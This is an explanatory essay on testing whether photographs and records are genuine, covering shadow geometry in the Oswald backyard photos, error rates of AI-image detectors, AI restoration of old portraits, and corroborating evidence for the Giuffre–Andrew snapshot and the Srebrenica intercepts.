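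Many tests in digital forensics look for traces of a digital camera, such as the noise pattern of its sensor. On a scan, they detect traces of the scanner instead, which don't show whether the original photograph was genuine. In *A 3-D Stability Analysis of Lee Harvey Oswald in the Backyard Photo* (2015), Pittala, Whiting and Farid favour tests based on physics, partly because these still work on small, low-quality images.

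### Tracing shadows back to the light

The sun is so far away that its rays are effectively parallel when they reach the ground. In a photograph, parallel lines seem to converge, as railway tracks do, and the same is true of lines that join objects to their shadows. To see why, measure positions from the lens, with Z as the distance in front of the camera and f as the focal length. A point at (X, Y, Z) appears in the picture at (fX/Z, fY/Z). Now move a distance t from that point along the sun's direction (a, b, c). The position in the picture becomes:

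x = f(X + ta) / (Z + tc)

y = f(Y + tb) / (Z + tc)

As t grows, this approaches (fa/c, fb/c). That limit doesn't depend on X, Y or Z, so the lines from every object in the scene converge on the same point, called the vanishing point. If the sun is exactly side-on to the camera, c is zero and the lines stay parallel in the picture.

The test itself needs only a ruler:

1. Find places where it is clear which point on an object cast which point of a shadow, such as the tip of a post.
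2. Draw a straight line through each pair of points and extend it, beyond the edge of the picture if necessary.
3. Check whether all the lines meet at one point. Two lines nearly always meet somewhere, so the test needs at least three.
4. Where a shadow is blurred, draw the two outermost lines that could be right. The wedges between these lines should all overlap somewhere.

If a nearby lamp lit the scene, the lines joining each shadow to the part of the object that cast it meet at the lamp's position in the picture. Cropping or stretching a copy doesn't spoil the test, because straight lines stay straight and still meet. A phone photo of a print works too, even at an angle, if the print is flat and the lens doesn't noticeably bend lines. The most common mistake is matching a shadow with the wrong part of the object, particularly on a rounded surface such as a face.

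### Oswald in the backyard

On 23 November 1963, the day after President Kennedy's assassination, Dallas detectives found photographs of the suspect, Lee Harvey Oswald, among his belongings. They show him in a backyard with a pistol at his hip, holding a rifle and two left-wing newspapers. When police showed him an enlargement that evening, he said someone had put his head on another person's body. He was shot dead the next day. Magazines then added to the suspicion that the picture was fake by retouching it for publication, which made details of the rifle differ between versions.

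The House Select Committee on Assassinations' *Photograph Authentication* describes how a panel of photographic experts examined the pictures for Congress in the late 1970s. The panel had three poses but only one original negative. Police had found a second negative, but no official record explains what happened to it. Apart from the surviving negative, the panel accepted only prints made directly from a negative.

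Critics said the shadows in the pictures of Oswald pointed in inconsistent directions. The panel drew lines from part of a stairway, the butt of the pistol, the muzzle of the rifle and Oswald's nose to their shadows, and the lines met at a single point. Critics also claimed that the shadows contained no detail and that a forger had therefore painted them in. When the panel printed the pictures lighter, it could see grass, a small branch and part of a newspaper inside the shadows. A high-contrast copy could have hidden these details.

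In many copies a line runs across Oswald's chin, where critics thought a forger had joined the head to the body. The panel found no join on the negative or the early prints. It explained that copying can turn several light greys into one and several dark greys into another, which gives a soft shadow a hard edge. One kind of computer enhancement showed very fine, broken lines in the chin, but it produced similar, fainter lines on a negative known to be genuine, so the panel thought the enhancement might have created them.

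Some critics also believed that a forger had pasted different figures onto copies of one background. If a photographer moves slightly between shots, a nearby post shifts against the fence behind it. The panel measured the gaps between the post and the pickets on its left (a) and right (b). Copies of a single background would give the same ratio b/a at any enlargement. The ratio differed between two of the pictures at all three heights where the panel measured it. Through a stereo viewer, the two pictures also combined into a scene with depth, with the post in front of the fence. To fake this, a forger would have had to shift every object by the right amount for its distance.

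Two outside experts had called the backyard photographs composites, but both had worked from copies. One, an analyst with the Canadian defence department, said he had spent less than an hour on "very poor copies" and done no scientific tests. The other, Malcolm Thompson, had given his opinion in a 1978 BBC documentary. He accepted most of the panel's findings but still found the chin suspicious. The committee's own photographic consultant, Groden (1979), also dissented, complaining in *Comments on the Panel's Report* that the committee had used only the arguments of one critic, Jack White, on these photographs.

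In the photograph of Lee Harvey Oswald in a yard, the shadow under his nose still looks wrong to many people. It also looked wrong to Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, when he first saw it, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Is That Photo a Fake* (2013). In 2009 Farid built a 3D model of Oswald's head and parts of the yard. Live Science's *Incriminating Photo of Lee Harvey Oswald Not Faked* reports that the sun alone could explain all the shadows. Farid noted that people are poor at judging shadows and three-dimensional shapes by eye.

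Others had argued that Oswald seems to be leaning too far to stay upright. Pittala and colleagues posed a digital body of his height, 1.75 metres, until it matched the photograph. They divided a weight of 64.4 kg among 14 body parts and added a 3.4 kg rifle and a 1 kg pistol. The centre of mass is the average position of all these parts, weighted by mass:

centre of mass = sum of (mass × position) / total mass

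A person is balanced if the point directly below their centre of mass falls inside the area that their feet enclose. Oswald's point fell well inside this area. The researchers then ran a million trials in which they moved the centre of each body part in a random direction by up to 10 cm. Only 0.01 per cent of the trials gave an unstable pose. The shadows and the length of the rifle also fitted the model.

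The million trials are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If the errors in the body parts are independent, they mostly cancel out, and with these masses the overall centre of mass would typically move only about 2 cm sideways. A single photograph gives poor information about depth, so someone posing the model by hand could place the whole upper body too far forward or back. Such an error would move the centre of mass much further, and the trials would hardly ever include it. Pittala and colleagues acknowledge that several 3D arrangements could fit the same picture. They set out to show that at least one plausible arrangement exists, which is enough to answer the claim that the pose is impossible.

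The balance test doesn't address Oswald's own claim that someone had put his head on another man's body. The other man would have been standing in a real yard, and presumably he was balanced too, so the test has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between a genuine photograph and that kind of composite. The shadow test is more useful here, because a head photographed elsewhere would probably have been lit differently. Farid thought it highly improbable that anyone could have made such a perfect forgery with 1963 technology, but that is a judgement about what forgers of the time could do, and the geometry alone can't establish it.

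Image analysis can therefore refute a stated reason for doubt, but it can't prove that a picture is genuine. A careful forgery or a photograph of a staged scene would also pass. The positive evidence for the backyard photographs came mostly from other sources. Marks on the surviving negative matched Oswald's camera, his wife said she had taken the pictures, and he had signed the back of one print by 5 April 1963, more than seven months before the assassination.

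For a "scan" that first appears in 2026, the value of consistent shadows as evidence that it is genuine depends on how often image generators get shadows wrong, which changes with each new model. Inconsistent shadows would still be good evidence against a picture if the examiner has matched the points correctly and ruled out a second light source.

### How AI-image detectors work

A developer builds a typical detector by training a neural network on many labeled photographs and AI-generated images until its scores separate the two groups. A threshold then turns each score into a verdict. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) divides detectors into three main families. The first looks for patterns that generators leave when they enlarge an image internally. The second trains a small classifier on top of a large network that has already learned general features of pictures. The third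 mostly tests how well an AI model can reproduce the image.

The third approach compresses an image, decodes it and measures how much it has changed. Many generators first make a compressed description of a picture and then use a program called a decoder to turn it into pixels, so their images barely change when compressed and decoded again. A photograph usually changes more. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) found that with a generator's exact decoder, this method caught 94 to 100 per cent of the images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, at a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of genuine photographs. With a nearly identical decoder, it caught only 7 to 42 per cent, so someone who doesn't know which generator a forger used can't count on the higher figure.

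Detectors can also learn to separate real images from fakes by incidental features, such as size or file format. In one widely used test collection, Pandey found that every real photograph was exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated images was. Software could classify nearly all of them correctly by checking the width. In another collection, the real images are JPEGs and the fakes are in a different format. If an archive exports all its scans at the same width and quality, a detector that relies on such features might wrongly flag a whole collection or pass every fake in it.

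Blur is a particular problem for old pictures, which may be soft because of the lens, camera shake or repeated copying. After Pandey slightly blurred genuine photographs and saved them again, an existing detector, AEROBLADE, flagged 48 per cent of them as fake. One version of Pandey's own detector flagged 39.9 per cent when trained without blurred photographs and 4.0 per cent when trained with them, though adding them also reduced the share of fakes it caught by 8.6 percentage points. Developers could presumably train detectors on grainy, faded or scratched scans in the same way.

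### False alarms on genuine pictures

The figures developers advertise for their detectors tend to come from images much like those they trained on. Von Stryk and Keuper ran twelve detectors, eleven published ones and a variant of their own, on 9,115 smartphone photographs, though they ran one slow detector on only 738. The detectors flagged between 17 and 91 per cent of the photographs as AI-generated when their thresholds were set on recent AI images. One detector flagged 0.2 per cent with a threshold set on older AI images and 39.1 per cent with one set on recent AI images.

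Those rates are high partly because the researchers set each threshold where the detector would miss fakes at the same rate as it flagged real pictures. On hard material, a detector set this way makes many errors of both kinds. A stricter threshold would flag fewer real pictures, but it would also catch few fakes. When the researchers allowed only 5 per cent of the real images in the recent test set to be flagged as fake, no detector caught more than 13.5 per cent of the fakes.

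Commercial tools did better in a small test. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five of them on 15 genuine news photographs. The study was for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. On average, the tools flagged 13.3 per cent of the photographs. Two flagged none, while the worst flagged six. Someone who wanted to discredit one of these photographs could therefore have succeeded with at least six of the 15 by trying all five tools.

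Compression seems to make errors more likely. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which tests a combination of five detectors, reports 66 false alarms and 40 missed fakes among 2,000 images. The misclassified images were more compressed, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36 for the others. Combining detectors didn't remove the problem, because three of the five depended on the fine detail that compression destroys.

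No one seems to have published a false-alarm rate for a large set of scanned film or prints. The closest evidence is a warning from Elisabeth Bik, who looks for manipulated images in research. She says in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* that checking tools might wrongly flag low-contrast images from older papers. An archive could measure the rate itself by running a detector on a thousand scans it made before 2014, since none of them can contain modern AI-generated content.

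*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 638 genuine photographs, mostly of the kinds of subject that appear in the news, and on 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated publicly. False-alarm rates ranged from 1.4 to 49.5 per cent across the systems. The table applies the rates for four systems to an imaginary archive of a million genuine scans and 1,000 AI fakes.

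| System | False-alarm rate | Genuine scans flagged | Fakes caught | Share of flagged items that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.57% | 15,700 | 600 | 3.7% |
| PE-518 | 1.72% | 17,200 | 228 | 1.3% |
| B-Free | 3.13% | 31,300 | 363 | 1.1% |
| FakeVLM | 49.53% | 495,300 | 665 | 0.1% |

Even with the best of these systems, 96 out of every 100 flagged scans would be genuine. An archivist who withdrew everything that Gemini flagged would remove 15,700 real records and leave 400 fakes in place. The figure of 15,700 is uncertain because it is based on ten errors on 638 photographs. Even if old scans were no harder to judge than news pictures, the true number could reasonably be from about 8,000 to 29,000.

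A flag from Gemini is more likely to be correct if the picture was already suspicious. Gemini flagged 60 per cent of the fakes and 1.57 per cent of the genuine photographs, so a flag multiplies the odds of a fake by about 38. If the odds were already even, as they might be for an unsourced picture on Facebook, a flag raises the probability of a fake to 97 per cent. A pass is much weaker evidence. Gemini passed 40 per cent of the fakes, so a pass multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by only about 2.5.

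General-purpose models like Gemini, the kind behind chatbots, did better on average than the dedicated detectors. This is surprising given the mistakes chatbots have made with news photographs. But these models can use background information about an event, and may have been trained on some of the circulating pictures, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Missing watermarks and AI restoration

Some companies put watermarks in the images their AI tools produce. If a checking tool finds one, that is good evidence that the company's software made or changed the file. If it finds none, the picture could still come from a generator that adds no watermark, or someone could have removed the mark, as Blachez and colleagues did when they cropped Gemini's watermark off their test images. Yu and colleagues describe an AI picture of a train with a visible watermark from OpenAI's video generator Sora.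 An OpenAI model rejected the full picture, citing the mark, but accepted a crop without it as plausible news footage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool can still read a watermark in 30 out of 100 AI fakes and in no genuine scans. The absence of a watermark then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, in favor of the image being genuine. This is hardly worth mentioning in a dispute, and the ratio would be closer to 1 if the forger knew about watermarks.

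A watermark can also appear on a version of a genuine photograph, because people use the same tools to restore old pictures. Myers, in *Genealogists Warn that AI Image Generators Threaten Historical Records*, describes a portrait of Margaret Thompson from about 1885. In September 2025 someone used a Google model to convert it to black and white, adjust the contrast and remove spots. The model also changed her mouth and nose, distorted her ear, altered the neckline of her dress and left out her brooch. An earlier restoration in Photoshop had used the same three steps without AI.

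The model did this because it generates a likely picture instead of cleaning the existing one. It fills in damaged areas from patterns in other images, and it may redraw undamaged areas too. If a descendant posts only the restored portrait, a sceptic can fairly object that the file contains AI-generated detail and that the face doesn't match other photographs of the same woman. Neither objection applies to the original print, but the sceptic may never see it.

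Even small edits can lead a detector to label a genuine image as AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues asked AI tools to improve the lighting in their 15 genuine photographs and blur unnecessary background details. Individual detectors then labelled between 27 and 93 per cent of the edited versions as AI-generated. In another case from the same article, a detector gave a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café a 96.9 per cent probability of being AI-generated, apparently because someone had applied a filter or made a light edit. Social media users cited the score as proof that Netanyahu was dead.

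According to Myers, the Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy recommends visibly labelling AI-modified pictures, citing the source and describing the changes. It also advises using such pictures only as illustrations, not as evidence of time, place or identity. These rules are sensible, but a label in a caption is lost when someone saves the image and posts it elsewhere. Families should therefore also keep an unretouched scan and put it online next to the restored version, so that people who search for the restored portrait may find both.

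### How well people can tell

People are a weak check on the software. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people classify pictures as real or AI-generated, 20 at a time. Their average accuracy was 54 per cent, when guessing would give about 50, and they improved little with repeated attempts. Pavão chose difficult examples, and people took only 7.3 seconds on average to answer, so a slower viewer with easier pictures might do better.

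Partly altered pictures are harder still. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes a test in which 153 people from ten countries judged whether AI had edited each image. They were right about 63.8 per cent of the edited images, but only 56.2 per cent when the researchers put the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited area. They were right about 71.6 per cent of the real images, which means they wrongly rejected more than a quarter of them.

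The largest of these studies appeared in November 2026. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, three scholars at Florida State University, asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text. Overall, they did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They performed at chance on images and audio, and below chance on video and text. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) gives the abstract.

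People also accepted synthetic images and audio too readily, but were too quick to dismiss genuine video and text as AI-generated. If the same is true of old records, a genuine film or letter may be at more risk of being wrongly dismissed than a genuine photograph. It may not be, because a scanned letter can show handwriting, stains and folds that a typed passage on a screen lacks.

Legal training made no difference in the study, and participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the type of material they judged least accurately.

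Several confident people can still be enough to get a picture removed online. PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* describes a photographer who posted a black-and-white picture taken on Tri-X film. It was removed after enough people were "convinced" that AI had made it, although the photographer could have shown them the negative.

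## Checking a record against independent evidence

The photographer whose Tri-X picture disappeared from the internet had a negative to show, but many people who need to defend an old picture have only a copy. They have to look for traces that the picture, or the event in it, left in places the owner never controlled. Such a trace is useful to the extent that a forger could not have planted it and did not know about it.

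Newsrooms and investigators usually start with the quickest checks. They look for the earliest dated copy, then for other frames from the same roll or by other photographers. They compare the scene with maps, weather records and equipment of the period. Interviews and searches through private papers take longest and often come last, although there is good reason to interview elderly witnesses earlier.

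### The earliest dated copy

A reverse image search finds only copies that somebody has put online, and the date beside a result is often the date of the web page. The search is mainly useful for finding a caption, since a photographer's name or a place gives the investigator words to look for in digitised newspapers, where most search tools cover only text. The investigator can then check books, the agency's index, and newspapers that survive only on microfilm or in bound volumes.

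An early copy of a picture gives the latest date the original could have been made. The copy in the *Daily Mirror* of 9 October 1962, for example, sets that limit for Meads's photograph of the Lightning. Most laboratory tests give an earliest date instead, as a film's edge marks do. With both kinds of evidence, an investigator can sometimes narrow the date to a few years.

Newspapers printed photographs as dots, typically 65 to 85 to the inch, so a picture six inches wide is only about 400 to 500 dots across. That is enough detail to confirm who stood where, but not to check whether somebody later retouched an eye. Newspapers also changed pictures between editions, and a library may have kept only one edition. Failing to find a picture in newspapers is therefore no evidence against a family snapshot, and only weak evidence against other pictures unless the owner claims they were widely published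 at the time.

Newspapers and other widely distributed publications are hard to forge afterwards because so many people have copies. In 1954 the publishers of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* sent subscribers new pages, including a long entry on the Bering Sea, to replace the entry on Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief whom the regime had just executed. The government could make its own citizens replace the pages, but it had no power over libraries abroad, which kept the originals.

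Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forger has a 90 per cent chance of altering any one library's copy of a newspaper unnoticed. The chance of succeeding at 40 unconnected libraries is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5 per cent. The forger would also have to find the copies kept in private homes, which nobody has listed.

The word "unconnected" is important here. If 40 libraries bought prints of the same microfilm, they all have whatever was on the master, including any page that somebody swapped before the filming. If they subscribe to the same online database, they are all looking at one company's file, and a change to that file reaches every reader at once. Many libraries discarded their bound newspapers after buying microfilm, so there are fewer independent copies than the catalogues suggest. In a serious dispute, it is worth asking someone to look at the paper itself in at least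 one place. (Hash registries try to get similar protection for scans by cryptography.)

Dispersed copies protect a picture only from changes after publication, not from retouching at the agency beforehand.

### Other frames, places and witnesses

Frames taken before and after a disputed picture can show where the photographer stood and what the people in it did next, which is why the AP investigators wanted more of the roll from Trang Bang. They can also show more of the landscape. Robert Capa's picture of a Spanish militiaman apparently at the moment of death shows little except the man, a slope and the sky. The French magazine *Vu* published it in September 1936, and the usual caption placed it at Cerro Muriano, north of Córdoba. In 2009 the Spanish scholar José Manuel Susperregui compared the hills in other frames from the sequence with the countryside around Córdoba and matched them to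 Espejo, about 50 kilometres away.

As far as local historians know, there was no fighting at Espejo when Capa was there, so the match strengthened an old suspicion that the men were acting. But some of Capa's defenders suggested that a distant sniper had hit a man who was posing. Nobody has found the negative, but even a perfect one could not show whether the man died.

It is easiest to work out where a photograph was taken from fixed landmarks at different distances. If a church tower lines up with a notch in the hills behind it, the camera must have been on the line that runs through both. A second pair of landmarks gives another line, and the camera was where the two cross. If the buildings are gone, old maps, street directories and aerial photographs can help show where they stood.

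The sun can test a caption's date and time. On a given day, its height above the horizon follows from this formula:

sin(height) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination is the sun's angle north or south of the equator on that date. The hour angle is 15 degrees for every hour before or after local solar noon. In London on Christmas Day, the sun gets no higher than about 15 degrees, so a person 1.75 metres tall casts a shadow at least 6.5 metres long on level ground. If people in a picture captioned "Hyde Park, Christmas 1944" have shadows shorter than their height, the date or the place is wrong.

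Weather services kept daily observations, which can be used to test a caption that mentions snow or a cloudless sky. They are less useful for a shower, which may have missed the weather station. Clothing and equipment, like materials tested in a laboratory, can rule out a date more easily than they can confirm one. A cap badge that an army introduced in 1943 rules out 1941, but a correct badge proves little, since collectors and re-enactors own plenty of them. Serial numbers and number plates are more helpful because they lead to other records. Anyone who can read the serial number XG332 on the tail of a Lightning fighter can look up that aircraft's history. When one of these checks fails, the most likely explanation is still a wrong caption.

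A witness should describe the scene before seeing the picture again, because people who have known a famous photograph for decades may remember it better than the event itself. It helps to ask about details that someone else can check, such as which camera the photographer used, what else was on the roll and who drove home. An account that the witness wrote down before the dispute began is stronger evidence than a more detailed one given afterwards.

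Private papers can be the most persuasive evidence. A darkroom invoice, an expenses claim or a letter to a sister may mention a picture in passing, and the writer usually had no idea that anyone would doubt it. Such papers are hard to find, and some become public only because a court or a government forces their release.

### The photograph of Virginia Giuffre and Prince Andrew

In February 2011 the *Mail on Sunday* published a snapshot of Prince Andrew, now Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, with his arm around the waist of Virginia Giuffre, who was 17 when it was taken. Behind them stands Ghislaine Maxwell, who is now serving a 20-year sentence for child sex trafficking and other crimes connected with the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Giuffre, who died in 2025, accused Andrew of sexual abuse. He denies her accusations, says he does not recall meeting her, and settled her lawsuit in 2022 without admitting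 wrongdoing. If the picture is genuine, it is evidence that the three were together, but it is not evidence of what happened afterwards.

*Email appears to confirm photo of former Prince Andrew and Virginia Giuffre* (Regan, 2026) summarises Giuffre's account of the picture. She said it was taken on 10 March 2001 at Maxwell's London house, with her disposable Kodak FunSaver. Epstein allegedly pressed the shutter. She had the film developed in West Palm Beach, Florida, three days later.

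The well-known picture is a copy. In 2011 Michael Thomas, a New Zealand photographer working for the newspaper, met Giuffre at a hotel in Australia. As Thomas recalls in the Otago Daily Times' *Controversial Prince Andrew photo not a fake*, she took out an envelope of about 14 photographs, and he laid this one on a table and photographed it. He took more than 30 frames of the front and three of the back. According to PetaPixel's *Photographer Who Copied Prince Andrew Photo says it is 'Not Fake'*, the back has the line "000 #15 13Mar01 Walgreens One Hour Photo". Joel VanHemel, a photographic expert in Florida who examined the back for the newspaper, took 000 to be the order number and 15 the number of the negative.

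The original print is missing. Giuffre testified in a 2016 deposition, described by The Daily Beast, that she gave it to the FBI in 2011, that the FBI copied and returned it that year, and that it was "probably in some storage boxes" in Sydney. But *Ghislaine Maxwell Claims the Prince Andrew Photo is Fake* (Ward, 2023) quotes a spokesperson for Giuffre's lawyer as saying in April 2021 that the FBI still had it. Andrew's lawyers asked for the original that November and did not get it.

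Andrew told the BBC in 2019 that "nobody can prove whether or not that photograph has been doctored", and called the picture a photograph of a photograph of a photograph. Maxwell said in a 2023 interview from prison that she was sure it was fake and that there had never been an original. Neither blamed AI. As with Meads's photograph, an early newspaper copy would rule out AI but is little help against a claim of doctoring.

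Thomas argued that faking the picture with the technology of 2011 would have taken a very skilled person. This is a weak argument because Photoshop had been on sale for two decades. The stamp on the back is much better evidence. A photo lab's machine prints such a line while it makes the print, so if the line is genuine, any doctoring happened before 13 March 2001, when hardly anyone had heard of Giuffre. A forger at that time would have had to get the composite onto a roll of film or into a machine that accepted digital files. A forger in 2011 would have needed a similar machine with its clock set back, or some other way to imitate the line on suitable paper. The newspaper's "virtually impossible" is therefore too strong, but forging the line would have been a lot of work for a detail on the back of a snapshot.

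Everything known about the stamp comes from Thomas's photographs. Somebody could in principle have photographed the front of one print and the back of another. An independent examiner could test this by going through Thomas's unedited files in order and looking for the same bent corner or crease on both sides. The other prints in the envelope could also help. A print from the same order, with a neighbouring negative number and the same date, would serve the same purpose as the frame before or after on a strip of film. None of the published accounts seems to describe the backs of those prints. The copy that Giuffre said the FBI made would also be valuable because the newspaper was not involved in making it, but the bureau declined to tell The Daily Beast whether it had ever received the photograph.

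The clothing is weak evidence that the photograph is fake. Andrew said he was in travelling clothes, not what he would have worn in London. Lady Victoria Hervey, a former girlfriend of his, pointed out on Instagram that Giuffre wore what looks like the same outfit to a party in France. Andrew's lawyer, Melissa Lerner, told The Daily Beast that Giuffre had described buying new clothes for both occasions. But people wear the same clothes more than once and misremember shopping trips. The outfit would be stronger evidence of a composite if Giuffre's pose and the light on her also matched a picture from the party, which could then have been the source, but nobody appears to have produced such a picture.

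Andrew also said he was at a Pizza Express in Woking that day. IBTimes UK's *Andrew Said He Was at Pizza Express During Epstein Accuser's Claim* (2026) reports that the chain's own inquiry could neither verify nor disprove this. Even a confirmed visit that afternoon would not rule out a photograph taken in London that night.

Then two sets of private emails came out. In 2025 Democrats on a US House committee published a July 2011 message from Epstein, as The Daily Beast's *Ghislaine Maxwell Confirmed Photo of Prince Andrew and Epstein Accuser Is Real* recounts. Epstein wrote of an unnamed woman that "yes she had her picture taken with Andrew". In early 2026 the US Justice Department released a January 2015 email from a "G Maxwell" to Epstein, headed "draft statement". According to the draft, a woman met several of the writer's friends in London, including Prince Andrew. The writer also mentioned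 a photograph from the occasion and guessed that the woman had wanted it to show to people she knew.

Journalists wrote only that the emails "appear" to confirm the picture. The woman's name is blacked out in the second email, and kmfm's *Epstein files email appears to contradict Andrew's claims about photo with accuser*, which carries a Sky News report, notes that her identity "cannot be certain", though the details point to Giuffre. Both emails were written after the picture was published, so the writers could have been relying on the newspaper rather than their own memories. That is less likely for Maxwell, who is in the picture and should know whether she stood there. She was also drafting her own defence, and it would have been convenient to call the picture a fake.

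### What the evidence adds up to

Likelihood ratios can show roughly how these pieces of evidence combine. The numbers below are illustrative, and others could reasonably choose different ones. Either the picture is an unaltered photograph of the three people together, or somebody added Andrew to it.

If the picture is genuine, the chance that Maxwell would write such a draft and that it would come to light can be assumed to be 20 per cent. If the picture is a composite, the assumed chance is 2 per cent, which gives a ratio of 10. The second figure changes if Epstein has already written his email. If the picture were a composite, something must have led him to accept it, such as a false memory or a wish to appear candid. Maxwell was close to him and was sending him her drafts, so the same thing might well have influenced her. The chance of her draft if the picture is a composite might then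 rise to about 7 per cent, and the ratio would fall to about 3.

Thomas's impression that the print was ordinary also adds little evidence once the stamp has been counted, because a forger careful enough to produce the right stamp would probably make a convincing front too.

| Evidence | Ratio on its own | Ratio given the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Lab stamp in the 2011 copy photographs | 10 | 10 |
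| Thomas saw nothing wrong with the print | 2 | 1.2 |
| The original is missing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Epstein's email of 2011 | 10 | 10 |
| Maxwell's draft of 2015 | 10 | 3 |
| All of it together | 1,000 | 180 |

Treating the pieces of evidence as independent makes the combined evidence look more than five times as strong as it is. This hardly matters for someone who began with even odds that the picture is genuine, because the probability comes out at 99.9 per cent if independence is assumed and 99.4 per cent if it isn't. Someone who began at ten to one against, perhaps because the newspaper paid Giuffre $140,000 for the picture, would reach 99 per cent with that assumption and about 95 per cent without it.

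A harsher sceptic could give the stamp and Epstein's email ratios of only 3 each, and Maxwell's draft 1.5. The total would then be about 8, and someone who started at ten to one against would end slightly below even odds. But that result requires both strong initial suspicion and treating a dated lab stamp and a private remark by the alleged photographer as weak evidence. The evidence fairly clearly favours a genuine photograph.

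The denials are not in the table because they would change the result little. People wrongly shown in a fake picture would almost certainly deny that it was real, but so would many people embarrassed by a real one. A denial is therefore only a little less likely if the picture is real than if it is fake, which gives a ratio just below 1.

The calculation also tests only one kind of doctoring. Andrew told the BBC that he could not be certain the hand on Giuffre's waist was his. The emails can't show whether the hand was added to a real photograph of the three together, because both writers would have said the same about a picture without it. Only examining the negative, the print or Thomas's close copies could settle that.

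### The Srebrenica intercepts

Independent evidence of this kind had to support much more in the Srebrenica trials. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army (VRS) captured the town and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. The Bosnian government's army had been listening to VRS radio links from hilltop posts. An operator told the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY transcript) that his unit taped any interesting conversation and then wrote it down from the tape. *General Krstic Trial* (2000), by the Institute for War & Peace Reporting, adds that the operators reused the tapes because they were short of cassettes. For most conversations, the earliest surviving record was therefore a notebook entry handwritten by the VRS's opponents in the war.

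Prosecutors received the first transcripts in March 1998 and 134 notebooks the following month. They received more notebooks in 1999 and two boxes of audio tapes in 2000, according to *Checking Authenticity of Intercepted Conversations* by SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal. The investigators were sceptical at first.

In 2000, lawyers for Radislav Krstić, a VRS general, asked the judges to reject all the notebooks. According to IWPR, they complained that many pages had no date, that the typed versions often differed from the handwriting, and that the books looked like "private notebooks". The prosecutor, Mark Harmon, replied that the operators had been writing for their own army, whose soldiers' lives depended on accuracy, and not for a future court. His reasoning was close to Jenkinson's argument for trusting archives. The judges admitted the notebooks.

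Zdravko Tolimir, another general, made a more specific accusation at his own trial ten years later. Investigators had asked for the intercepts in 1995 but got none until 1998. According to SENSE's *Tolimir*, he said Bosnian state security had spent those three years either inventing the conversations or removing the ones it didn't like.

The judges in these trials had several reasons for relying on the intercepts. The operators came to court, about twenty of them in the trial of Vujadin Popović and other officers, and some identified their own handwriting. Operators at different posts had also sometimes written down the same conversation. The Leiden Guidelines' *D. Intercepts*, a digest of tribunal rulings, explains that the judges in two trials gave weight to such pairs because the versions differed slightly or not at all. Two people listening to a bad line would be expected to differ slightly,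 whereas someone copying a finished text would tend to match it exactly. But both posts belonged to the same army, so the pairs are better evidence against a mistake by one operator than against fabrication by the service.

An intercept by another country's service is more independent. At Tolimir's trial, an investigator compared two records of a conversation on 9 October 1994, one of them Croatian. The ICTY transcript gives the times as 19:05 and 19:15. The other version was marked "Translation from English", which reasonably worried Tolimir because it suggests that someone else had handled the text first.

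The best evidence came from the VRS itself. According to the intercepts, an officer told the VRS security chief Ljubiša Beara at about 11 a.m. on 13 July 1995 that his men had captured some 400 Muslims at Konjević Polje. By about 2 p.m. there were around 1,000, and Beara told him to cram them all into a sports field. Stephanie Frease, a former investigator, matched the intercepts to a VRS regiment's order of the same day about 1,000 prisoners in the area, and to an aerial photograph of a football field full of people.

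The order is stronger evidence than the photograph. The United States showed the UN Security Council aerial pictures of prisoners on a football field in the area in August 1995, so a forger working between then and 1998 could have known about the field. The order, however, was an internal document of the enemy's army.

SENSE's *VRS Documents Confirm Authenticity of Intercepted Conversations* reports an example from Richard Butler, an American military analyst who worked for the prosecution. In one intercept, someone says that 500 litres of fuel must go to Popović. Three years later, a record of the same fuel turned up in a captured VRS document. Butler said that to fake the intercept at the time, Bosnian soldiers would have had to sneak into a VRS office during the killings, read the document and put its details into an invented conversation, without knowing whether anyone would ever find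 the document.

Butler's argument assumes that a forger was working in 1995, but the forger in Tolimir's account could have worked until 1998. International troops seized most of the VRS papers in early 1998, at about the time the intercepts were arriving in The Hague. A forgery based on those papers would have required someone to leak them to Sarajevo almost at once and the operators to work the details into 134 notebooks within weeks, which is hard to believe. The fuel delivery is also better evidence than a dramatic order to kill would have been, because a forger would have little reason to invent it and no way to guess the right amount of fuel.

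In the Popović case, a defence expert, Đuro Rodić, argued that hills and other obstacles would have kept the Bosnian army from hearing the VRS links. Even if he were right, the notebooks' agreement with VRS papers would still need explaining. *Radio Relay Link*, by the IRMCT, the UN body that took over the tribunal's remaining work, records that the judges found the intercepts reliable and saw no evidence of falsification. They relied on 213 of them, along with other evidence. In Tolimir's case, the judges accepted that tampering was theoretically possible, but held that independent corroboration and the overwhelming body of other evidence outweighed that possibility.

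Matches with VRS papers are much better evidence against invention than against selection. If state security had removed whatever harmed its own side, the remaining conversations would still be genuine and would still match. Frease testified that she had seen no pattern suggesting selection, and her testimony carries some weight because she had spent years with the material. The missing dates in the notebooks suggest they were not forged, since a forger would probably have remembered to write the dates in, but they also make a missing page harder to notice.

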